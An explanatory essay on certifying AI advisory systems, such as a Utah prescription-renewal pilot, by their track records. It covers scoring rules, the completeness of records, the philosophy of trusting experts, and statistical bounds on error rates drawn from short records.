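# Certifying AI systems for advisory roles by their track records

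## Track records, certificates and advisers: the basic ideas

An AI system has an advisory role when it recommends or forecasts and someone else decides or acts. Doctors, officials and investors can take such advice, but most of them cannot check it for themselves. One remedy is a certificate from an independent body that vouches for the system, so that each user does not have to assess it alone. As evidence, the body could use the system's track record, the full list of its past judgements with a score for each.

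Doctronic, a health technology company, runs a system in Utah that recommends whether to renew prescriptions, under an agreement with the state. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system handles 30-, 60- and 90-day renewals of medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed. It may not issue new prescriptions or change a treatment plan, and in the pilot's first phase a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. A doctor who has never heard of the company might have forty of the system's recommendations to sign in one morning. What would entitle her to rely on them?

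### Three grounds for a certificate

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for this kind of work, defines certification as a "third-party attestation", which states that something fulfils specified requirements. The third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user. Certifying an adviser therefore means stating that it meets a given standard for a given scope, which is the range of cases the certificate covers. "Renewals of blood-pressure medicines for adults" is a scope, but "medicine" is far too wide to be one. Certifiers can also be wrong. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a British government blog post, discusses false positives, which are certificates granted to holders that do not comply, and links them to a race to the bottom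 among certifiers.

A certifier can proceed on three grounds: examination, inspection and track record.

In an examination, the certifier asks questions it already has the answers to and marks the replies. From the results, it must infer that the adviser will do as well on real requests, which come with gaps in the medical history and from patients no examiner anticipated.

In an inspection, the certifier looks at how the adviser works and how its makers built it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype that gives a template for such a certificate. The assurance team interviews people in the organisation and reads documents, then rates five stages of the system's life, from the formulation of the problem to monitoring after release. The lowest of the four ratings is for inadequate access, so a company that refuses access cannot pass by default. The team observes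 the process and must infer that a sound process yields sound advice.

With a track record, the certifier observes how real advice turned out but must infer that future cases will resemble past ones and that the adviser has stayed the same. ISO/IEC's vocabulary distinguishes verification, which can confirm a claim about results already obtained, from validation, which can confirm that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A track record is suited to verification, but the doctor with forty recommendations on her desk needs validation.

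Philosophers of computing have sorted the evidence in similar ways. *Grounds for trust* (2019), on computer simulations, lists four sources of reliability: checks of the program against its mathematics and against measurement, agreement among differently built models, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. It rates expert knowledge as weak on its own. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, distinguishes justification by tracing an algorithm's inner workings from justification by evidence outside the algorithm, and defends the latter. This outside evidence includes much more than a track record, such as the competence of the builders and the standards of their research community. A certifier can also combine grounds. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* reports a working group's call for joint certificates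 that cover both an organisation's management system and its product.

Certifiers need less expertise to use a track record than to write an examination. Someone who doesn't know pharmacology can't write a good examination in it, but can still see that a patient ended up in hospital. However, outcomes may be missing exactly where advice is most valuable. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers AI advisers that judge whether other AI systems are safe. It requires them to show expertise, judgement and calibration in a variety of contexts and, separately, to give their best judgement when they are capable of it. It also notes that deferring to them is most useful where developers cannot evaluate the task on their own. Certifiers would then have to use a record from tasks that people can score to justify trusting the adviser on tasks that people can't.

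### Reliability, scope and version

The doctor wants to know the system's reliability, which is the probability that its next judgement within its scope is right. A track record is evidence of reliability but is distinct from it. Durán describes reliability as a propensity, "not merely a matter of track record". A new thermometer may be perfectly reliable before anyone has used it, and a guesser may have a perfect record after three lucky guesses.

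Reliability is also relative to a set of cases. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it across the kinds of cases in which people use the system for a given task. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that one can compare a system with a human across the whole population, the local community, or the patients with one disease. Suppose a system is right on 873 of 900 blood-pressure renewals and 77 of 100 antidepressant renewals. It is right 95% of the time overall, but only 77% of the time for patients renewing antidepressants. A certificate that gives only the overall figure would mislead those patients, even though the figure is accurate.

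Some frameworks give their verdicts a very narrow scope. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice in industrial plants, a verdict applies to one action record under one versioned profile of one plant, and it is not approval for deployment.

The adviser also needs a precise definition. A version is one fixed configuration of model, instructions, tools and settings, and any change makes a new version. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes an advisory chatbot that drew its answers from a store of 84,000 documents. Its operators rebuilt the store every week without reassessing the system. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the rate of fabricated answers from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. The case study attributes the rise to the rebuilt documents, so a certificate that named only the underlying language model would not have reflected it.

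### Two kinds of feedback

A system can be scored on outcome feedback, which is later information about what happened, such as whether the patient's blood pressure stayed stable or whether she had a bad reaction. This feedback is often slow and sometimes never comes. Many developers therefore report an agreement rate, the share of cases in which human reviewers agree with the system. Fortune (2026) reported one such rate, Doctronic's claim to match clinicians 99.2% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives another, reporting that the company's own physicians endorsed 91% of recommended renewals in the pilot's first five months.

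Neither number depends on patients' later health. The agreement rate stays high when the system and the physicians share a blind spot, even as patients come to harm, and it falls when the system notices something the physicians miss. An agreement rate measures how closely a system matches its reviewers, which is useful when there are good reasons to trust them.

A certifier can also check some properties of advice without waiting for reviewers or outcomes. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) tests whether a recommended trade is admissible as an action before any price moves, and finds that admissibility is separable from both agreement and return. An inadmissible trade might still make money, which is a reason not to base a certificate on outcomes alone.

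### Scoring a forecast by hand

If an adviser answers only yes or no, each answer can be marked right or wrong. Many advisers state probabilities instead, and a single outcome can't show that a forecast of 80% was wrong. Judging such an adviser requires a list of its forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

In an invented example, the renewal system assigns each of five patients a probability that a doctor will change the dose within 90 days. The outcome is 1 if the dose changes and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The last column scores a simple baseline that assigns every patient a probability of 0.4, the share of these patients whose dose changed.

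| Patient | Stated probability | Dose changed? | System's squared difference | Rival's squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | yes (1) | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.2 | no (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.8 | no (0) | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.8 | yes (1) | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | 0.36 |
| E | 0.2 | no (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Mean (Brier score) | | | **0.16** | **0.24** |

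Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The rival is perfectly calibrated, because its 40% forecasts came true 40% of the time. But it is no help to a doctor, because it gives her no way to tell patient A from patient B. It lacks resolution, the degree to which an adviser's forecasts separate cases that turn out differently. The system separates the patients, although it is less well calibrated, since its 80% forecasts came true two times in three and its 20% forecasts never did.

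The Brier score combines the two properties, and the arithmetic is short enough to do here:

- Calibration error is the squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency that followed it, averaged over the patients: [3 × (0.8 − 0.667)² + 2 × (0.2 − 0)²] / 5 = 0.027.
- Resolution is the squared gap between those frequencies and the overall share of 0.4, averaged in the same way: [3 × (0.667 − 0.4)² + 2 × (0 − 0.4)²] / 5 = 0.107.
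- Uncertainty depends only on the patients and not on the adviser: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The score is calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty: 0.027 − 0.107 + 0.240 = 0.16. The rival has neither calibration error nor resolution and is left with 0.24. (Meteorologists call the calibration term "reliability", which is not the same thing as the probability that the next judgement is right.)

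Squaring the errors gives an adviser a reason to state the probability it believes. If it believes the probability is p but states q, its expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen the expected score. A low score means little until it is compared with a simple baseline. For an event that affects one patient in a hundred, a constant forecast of 1% scores about 0.01, which looks excellent but reflects no skill. Five forecasts are also far too few to certify an adviser, and statisticians express this uncertainty with confidence bounds.

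### What makes a record complete

A complete record meets four conditions: it contains every judgement, all the judgements come from one identified adviser, the adviser made each one before the outcome, and the scores follow a rule fixed in advance. If any condition is not met, a poor adviser can end up with a good record.

**A track record should include every judgement.** Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site scores each AI model from these votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test several variants in private and publish only the score they liked. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 models. Every score is partly luck, so the best of 27 will on average overstate how good the model is. To measure the luck,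 the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The votes measure preferences rather than outcomes, but withholding bad results inflates a record of outcomes in the same way.

A random sample can stand in for the full list. The operators of the chatbot in *Governance-as-Code* reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers. Over time, these reviews would give a fair picture of all the answers if the 50 were drawn at random each day, but not if the operators chose them.

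**Made before the outcome.** Durán discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. On more than 1,850 photographs, it scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of accuracy. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of pictures. But this was a backtest, which scores a system on past cases with known outcomes. The photographs were already labeled, and the network did not forecast any convictions. Durán notes that developers can manufacture high accuracy by selecting the data and adjusting the settings. This is much easier when they already know the outcomes.

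**A rule fixed in advance.** ISO/IEC specify that an auditor's requirements must exist before the audit starts. The five patients show why. Suppose patient C's dose changed on day 95, and someone then decides that the limit should have been 100 days. C becomes a success, every squared difference in the column is 0.04, and the system's Brier score drops from 0.16 to 0.04, although no forecast has changed. Milder forms of this are hard to avoid in a live trial. In Utah, the state office and Doctronic adjusted the scope of data collection by agreement during the pilot. Doctronic also analysed the cases in which its own system and clinicians disagreed, though it used a risk scale from an earlier publication.

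**One identified adviser**

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that this version was optimised for conversation and was not the one then available to users. The Decoder (2025) reported that the standard version ranked 32nd when the site added it, but cautioned that score differences between models are often marginal. The site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Anyone who chose the standard version because of the second-place rank was relying on a different adviser's record.

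Good logging can supply much of this. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for recording joint work by people and AI systems, describes a hypothetical wealth-management firm that must answer a regulator's questions about two years of client advice. For each piece of advice, the log holds the AI's proposal, the human adviser's signed approval and the version of the firm's rubric then in force. The regulator could use the log to establish who gave which advice and under which rules. Someone would still have to collect outcomes to judge whether the advice was good.

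Even a complete record leaves four questions open. How much can we infer about the next case from a record of a given length? What feedback conditions allow outcomes to distinguish a good adviser from a poor one? How well do track records work for certifying people, who have been giving advice for much longer than AI systems? When a developer changes the model, how much of the old record still counts?

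## Can a layperson judge an expert by past results?

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form, in which a novice has to decide which of two putative experts to believe when they contradict each other. Scientists can judge a colleague's claims against their own opinions, but the novice has no opinions on the subject, or none that she would trust to settle the matter. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as necessarily blind. Goldman found that too pessimistic and looked for evidence that a novice could use without becoming an expert.

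### Five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five things the novice might look at:

- the arguments the experts give, and how well each answers the other
- agreement from additional experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", including degrees and licences
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

A novice will find it hard to judge experts by their arguments, because she usually can't tell whether the premises are true or whether they support the conclusion. She may notice that one expert rebuts every point and the other never does. Goldman accepts this as a sign of expertise but warns that a well-coached witness can give the same impression. The experts' interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors.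 But often both experts have something to gain.

Agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so even a thousand followers add no evidence that he is right. He uses Bayes's rule to show that a second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

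The same arithmetic applies to agreement rates for AI systems. Suppose a system recommends renewal for 95% of the patients for whom it is safe and 19% of those for whom it isn't. A recommendation is then five times as likely if the renewal is safe. If a reviewing physician signs 90% of the recommendations whether or not they are right, a signed recommendation is still five times as likely if the renewal is safe. If she signs 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, it is fifteen times as likely. A layperson can't tell from the agreement rate alone which kind of reviewer she is.

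Goldman holds that credentials also rest on agreement, since the people who award them check that candidates have mastered the methods and facts the awarders themselves accept. A certificate for an AI system is a credential of this sort. If a certifier bases it on past results, the user relies on the certifier to assess the track record.

### The eclipse in Santa Fe

Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best source of evidence for judging an expert. But marking an expert's past answers seems to require the expertise that the novice lacks. Goldman replies that a novice may be unable to check a statement at one time but able to check it at another.

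His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2001 an ordinary person could only guess whether the prediction was true, so for that person it was "esoteric". On that day in 2130, anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to check it, so it will be "exoteric". Suppose someone has made many such predictions and has repeatedly been right. A novice can infer that this person has special information and a method for using it, without learning astronomy or even finding out what the method is.

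Correct predictions are evidence of expertise only if they are hard to get right by luck. A person who announced every evening that there would be no eclipse tomorrow would be right for years. Goldman notes that many expert questions are hard to guess because they have a vast number of possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will help a patient. The layperson also needs predictions whose outcomes are already known. In Goldman's example, an astronomer predicts an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Few of the paper's first readers will be able to check that prediction, so they would have to judge the astronomer by earlier eclipses.

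Goldman concedes that novices can only occasionally find experts' track records. A juror, for example, has no chance to look up the histories of two expert witnesses. But Goldman thinks a few experts with checked records can give novices reason to trust many others, because those experts can train other people and vouch for them.

### Does reading a record take expertise?

Grundmann, in *Experts*, accepts the eclipse reasoning but thinks it applies in few cases. He says that astrophysics and chemistry make predictions, but that biology, history, politics, mathematics and philosophy aren't predictive in this sense. Scientists confirm many predictions in laboratories, and laypeople often can't understand the results. He adds that treating successful predictions as a sign of true theories presupposes scientific realism, which is controversial.

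The point about realism matters little for certifying advisers, because a doctor can do without a true theory if the recommendations are correct. A certifier can also hire people who understand laboratory results. But it can't produce outcomes in a field that has none, so Grundmann's objection still holds there. He proposes that laypeople trust the people science has selected through training, competition and criticism, and follow the consensus among them. An AI system hasn't been through that selection. Scientists could appraise it, but they would need their own evidence to do so.

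Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that applying any of Goldman's criteria well already takes expertise. For track records, he gives the example of a car mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the new pads work, you have evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but little evidence that you needed new ones. You could ask how often your friends' mechanics recommend a replacement, but your friends may drive differently or on different roads. For a fair comparison, Levy says, you would need a wide sample of drivers randomly assigned to mechanics. The same problem applies to AI advisers. A patient who stays well after renewing a prescription on an AI's advice might have stayed well without the medicine.

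In public controversies, people also dispute the outcomes. Levy cites estimates that the 2008 recession caused at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, but also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. If specialists can't agree on how many people died, a novice can't use the number to score their forecasts. Levy concludes that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Two people can both check credentials without being careless and still trust different experts, because one trusts mainstream universities and the experts they employ, while the other trusts a fringe institute and the experts it honours.

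Levy's objection can be partly answered because he is mostly concerned with disputes that persist. He allows that a record of repairs can help someone choose a mechanic, and he remarks that where records are easy to read, people have usually used them already. That remark applies less to a new AI adviser, whose record nobody has had a chance to use. An institution can also run the randomised comparison that no individual driver can. Levy ends by calling for institutions that bring the signs of trustworthiness closer to actual reliability, and compares them to the trade associations and stock exchanges that helped strangers do business. A good certifier would be one of these institutions. But its users would still be extending their trust in the certifier to the adviser, so Levy's objection would apply to their trust in the certifier.

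### Two simulations of trust by results

Levy doubts that people can read records correctly. Huang, in *Track Records*, uses a computer model to ask what would happen if they could.

In the model, a community of scientists estimates how often a coin lands heads, choosing among six possible values. At each step, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates her beliefs, with a degree of random error that varies by person. Each also predicts the next toss, and everyone can see everyone else's average Brier score. In one version, the scientists combine their own conclusions with the average opinion of their best-scoring colleagues. Some consult only the top 5%, others as many as the top half. In the comparison version, they rank each other the same way but form their beliefs from their own tosses alone. Huang ran the model for 100 steps and averaged the results over 600 runs.

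Consulting the best performers made the community less accurate and weakened the link between how sought-after a scientist was and how accurate her beliefs were. Huang attributes this to some early leaders being merely lucky and their errors spreading when others adopt their opinions. Once opinions have converged, even a perfect record hardly distinguishes one scientist from another. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who forecasts 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.2100, and one who forecasts 72% has 0.2104.

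Having the scientists wait for 50 tosses before consulting anyone helped most and greatly improved accuracy. The community also became as good at spotting its experts as in the comparison version, but this ability declined once opinions began to converge. Having half the scientists pick their informants at random helped less.

Unlike novices, these scientists each have their own evidence, so the model doesn't show that a layperson would do better to ignore records. It does suggest a risk if developers train new AI advisers on the outputs of whichever system is leading. The systems' records would become harder to tell apart, and an early lucky streak could shape all of them.

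Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, reach a more hopeful result using answers from real people. They use data from 376 Americans who gave probabilities for 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. In their simulation, each person becomes an agent with an urn that starts with one ball for every agent. In each round, an agent picks a claim at random, draws a ball and compares its own answer with that of the agent named on the ball. The simulation then reveals whether the claim is true, and the agent adds a ball to its urn for whichever of the two had the better Brier score, or for itself if they tied.

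After 1,000 rounds of a typical run, the correlation between how often others consulted an agent and how many claims it classified correctly was about 0.81. When the agents pooled their balls in a shared urn, a simple form of public reputation, they found the good judges faster. An agent that won one comparison by chance still kept its extra ball, and the benefit of consulting others shrank somewhat over time. Douven and Kriegeskorte stress that their agents don't reason about track records, although the balls work as a rough tally of past success. They also say they are describing how trust arises and leave open when it is justified.

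The models differ mainly in how reputation affects the experts. The 376 people had given their answers before the simulation began, so no one could move towards a leader's opinion, and the correct answer was revealed in every round. Huang's scientists influence each other from the start and never learn the coin's true bias. A certifier would do well to copy the favourable conditions by collecting each adviser's answers before it sees the others' and withholding rankings until the records are long enough to be informative. How long that takes is a statistical question, and psychologists have studied which kinds of feedback people can learn from.

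### Advice with no independent check

Both simulations include a truth against which the experts can be checked. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* considers fields where outsiders have no such check. Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if ordinary adults can recognise its successes, and "subtle" if only insiders can tell good results from bad. Axe-throwing is obvious because anyone can hand a self-declared expert an axe and see whether she hits a target. Particle physics is subtle, but outsiders have a reason to trust physicists because nuclear engineers depend on their work and anyone can see whether a reactor works.

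A cognitive island is a field that is subtle and has no link to an obvious one. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are plausible candidates. He also suggests that high finance, though not a true island, worked like one for a time before the mortgage crash because it was so hard for outsiders to check. On an island, people choose advisers using the same judgement they want the advisers to improve. In Nguyen's example, a Ku Klux Klan member looking for moral guidance will probably pick someone who makes him worse. People with fairly good judgement can still benefit from advice there, but advisers can't be relied on to protect people from their own bad judgement.

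The philosopher Sarah McGrath raises a related worry about morality. Sherman (2014), who challenges her arguments in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, takes them to imply that a person with controversial moral views has little basis for rating her own judgement above her opponents'. Two people who disagree about euthanasia can't simply compare their past successes, as weather forecasters can, because someone would first have to rule on which past moral judgements were successes, and they would probably disagree about the rulings too. Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert aren't independent of moral theory. A certifier would therefore have to take a side in moral theory to write a marking scheme for moral advice.

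*Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (McGrath 2011) poses a problem for people who believe in moral facts. If such facts exist, it is odd that deferring to a moral expert seems suspicious when deferring to experts on other subjects does not. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that moral deference seems suspicious because it looks like deference to an equal, someone no better placed to know. If so, the suspicion may be reasonable even if there are moral facts.

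### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Goldman's reasoning offers some support for using a record on questions people can score to judge answers to questions they can't. Repeated success is evidence of a method, and if the same method produces the unscored answers, they deserve some credit too. If a system very accurately forecasts drugs' side effects within 90 days, its ten-year forecasts for the same drugs are more credible than those from a source with no track record, although nobody can score them yet.

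How much credit past results deserve depends on the connection between the task that produced them and the task at hand. Reactors are a test of particle physics because engineers use the physics to build them. Nothing similar connects a system's record on drug interactions with its opinion on whether a frail patient should accept constant nausea for two more months of life. Levy notes that even real experts become unreliable when they settle questions outside their own field, including in neighbouring fields. Success sometimes doesn't carry over even within a field. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

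An AI system's track record calls for further caution because it may come from the work the system does best. Developers can correct mistakes they can detect, so the system has had the most correction on the same kinds of questions that people can score for its record.

A certifier can partly test whether a system's success on some types of question carries over to others. It could keep one type of checkable question out of the system's development, then see whether success on the other types predicts success on that one. If it does across many types, it becomes more reasonable to trust the system on questions that are merely slow or expensive to check. The test can't show whether the system is reliable on questions without an answer key, because every question in the test has one. It would be better to divide the frail patient's case in two. The system can forecast the nausea and the survival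 time, and a record can support those forecasts, but the record gives the system no authority to decide whether the trade between them is worth making.

### A good record without an explanation

Many AI systems are opaque, meaning that nobody can follow how they reach a particular output. The philosopher Alex London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that opacity needn't rule them out. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because experience showed that it worked. London recommends that regulators focus on demonstrating that a system is accurate for a specific use.

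Computational reliabilism provides a general theory. *Grounds for trust* set it out for simulations, and Durán has defended it for algorithms. It builds on Goldman's account of justification, in which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The theory accepts other kinds of evidence besides a history of success, and it doesn't justify relying on a track record alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* applies the theory to people and systems working together, and treats past cases in which the pair outperformed either alone as evidence that the pair is reliable.

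There are human precedents for relying on someone who can't give reasons. Grundmann describes the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as reaching correct solutions to hard problems without having proofs, and thinks laypeople should have deferred to him anyway. Grundmann also imagines Max, who can't do advanced mathematics and gets every answer from his friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician. Max's record would be superb, but it wouldn't show how he would perform without Andrew's help.

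Max's case is the best argument for wanting reasons as well as results. A record shows that an adviser succeeded under certain conditions, but people need to know why it succeeded to judge whether it would succeed under others. Without knowing which difference the network trained on identity photographs had picked up, nobody could say whether it would work on photographs from another source.

This is a stronger argument for giving explanations to certifiers than to users, because a certifier can employ specialists to test whether an explanation is true. A novice who receives a fluent account of why she should take a medicine is again relying on Goldman's first source of evidence, and Levy and Grundmann both warn that a skilled impostor can argue as well as an expert. For empirical advice within a well-tested scope, she may reasonably rely on the record and leave the explanation to the certifier.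 For moral advice there is no record to rely on, so she needs the reasons and has to assess them herself.

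## How much a record can prove: the statistics

Even if the prescription-renewal system never changes and nobody tries to game the test, its record can mislead, because any short list of results contains some luck. Statisticians can calculate how much luck to allow for, which depends mostly on the number of cases.

### A record without errors

The best record a certifier can hope for has no errors in it. Call the system's true error rate p, and assume that the cases are independent, so that an error on one makes an error on another no more likely. The chance of getting one case right is 1 − p, and the chance of getting n right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The certifier looks for the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

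(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Statisticians call 3/n the upper 95% confidence bound because a system with a higher error rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

| Cases, all correct | Rule of three (3/n) | Exact bound (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) | Roughly |
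|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.19% | 1 in 83 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% | 1 in 333 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.00999% | 1 in 10,000 |

Eypasch (1995) explained the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. None of the published series he selected included a major blood-vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or death. The upper bound for such an injury still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the series.

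One error in n cases raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. For 250 renewals, a single error raises the bound from 1.2% to 1.9%.

The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed an error. When a study reports no bad events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a certifier follows patients for 90 days, a thousand renewals with no recorded harm put no upper limit on the rate of kidney damage that appears after a year.

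### The worst case and the best guess

The bound is a worst case, and people sometimes want a best guess instead. Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. In one of their examples, 1 in 100 sepsis cases nationally ends in an avoidable death. A hospital changes its procedures and sees no such death among its next 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on the risk, while their formula gives an estimate of 0.8%, which they take as a sign that the new procedures reduced the risk. But 50 patients are weak evidence for that, because if the risk had stayed at 1%, the hospital would still have had a 61% chance of seeing no avoidable deaths.

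But assuming the worst case can mislead too. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes what happened when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The experimental screening programme had tested about 13,000 babies before her, all correctly negative. Her chance of having the disorder depended on how often the test gave false positives. Using the rule of three's upper bound on that rate, 3 in 13,000, her chance was 1.8%. After consulting medical experts, the three statisticians estimated the rate at 1 in 14,000, which raised her chance to 5.3%. The worst-case assumption about the test had therefore made the danger to Casey look about a third as large.

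A doctor faces the same calculation when deciding whether to believe the renewal system's warning that a patient is unsafe. If the certificate gives only a cautious error rate, she could dismiss warnings she should take seriously. The certificate would be more useful if it gave both a best estimate and a range.

### What the certifier believed beforehand

The estimate for Casey was Bayesian, meaning that it combined test results with experts' prior beliefs. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies the same approach to software that has run for a time t₀ without failing.

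They suppose that the software fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, so its chance of surviving for a further time t is e^(−λt). To represent near ignorance, they treat every value of λ as equally plausible at the start. After the failure-free run, Bayes's rule gives each value a weight of t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over all those values gives

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 1 in 11 chance of running for another 10,000. The formula for separate cases is almost the same. If every error rate was equally plausible at the start, an adviser with n correct answers and no errors has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of getting the next m right. After 1,000 renewals without an error, the chance of getting the next 1,000 right is just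 over 50%.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about the software they test. So they calculate how confident an engineer would have to be before a test to reach a given conclusion after it. In their example, an engineer wants to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. The engineer must have given it a 46% chance of lasting that long before the test began, so the test adds only four percentage points.

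Statisticians also disagree about which starting assumption best expresses ignorance. Winkler and colleagues compare several. After 20 cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate ranges from almost zero to 13%, depending on which one the analyst picks. In another of their examples, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the reaction rate at 1.8%. An analyst who expects beforehand that the new agent is about as safe as the old one gets 0.11%. Most of that reduction comes from the expectation, which may well be sound. But a certificate based on a track record should state how much of the confidence in the system comes from the record, and the simplest way is to publish the result with and without the certifier's prior beliefs.

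### Very low failure rates

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate the reliability that engineers wanted from aircraft software (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). A failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight implies about ten billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, so no feasible test could show that the software was this reliable, even if it was.

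Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run fast. If a system receives one input a month in service and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. AI advisers can work through stored cases much faster than patients arrive, but Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also determine whether each answer is right, which is the slow part with advice. A doctor who checked forty renewals every morning would need 750 mornings to get through the 30,000 in the last row of the table, and waiting for patients' outcomes would take even longer.

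*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore 2014) argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in every case. The reliability that certifiers require also matters. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines of the time never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand. About 30,000 cases without a failure can support a claim at that level. Most advisory roles need less reliability, since someone else makes the decision. But a system that makes ten million recommendations a year with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would still get a thousand of them wrong.

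### Telling two advisers apart

A certifier may also want to know whether one adviser is better than another. Suppose one is right 90% of the time and the other 85%, and the certifier gives them separate sets of cases. It accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equally good advisers, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The standard formula for the number of cases each adviser needs is

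(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The first two numbers come from the 5% and the 80%. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the difference, so small differences take very many cases to detect. Telling 90% from 89% would take about 14,700 cases per adviser.

The certifier can save effort by giving both advisers the same cases, because then only the cases where exactly one adviser is right count towards the comparison. If only the better adviser is right on 7% of cases and only the other is right on 2%, about 280 shared cases are enough.

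Short records also make ordinary results look alarming. *Measuring Hospital Performance Using Mortality Rates* gives the example of Ellenville Regional Hospital, where 2 of 42 pneumonia patients died in 2013. That is 4.8%, against the 2.1% expected for patients like these. A hospital performing as expected would have at least two deaths in 21% of years. If 20 of 420 patients had died, the death rate would be the same, but the chance of so many deaths would be about 1 in 1,750.

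### Luck among many candidates

Imagine 1,000 people who each predict ten coin tosses by guessing. There are 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. One has ten right and ten have nine right, so about eleven of the guessers will get nine or more. Anyone who sees only those records will think they have found remarkable forecasters. On the next ten tosses, the eleven will average about five correct.

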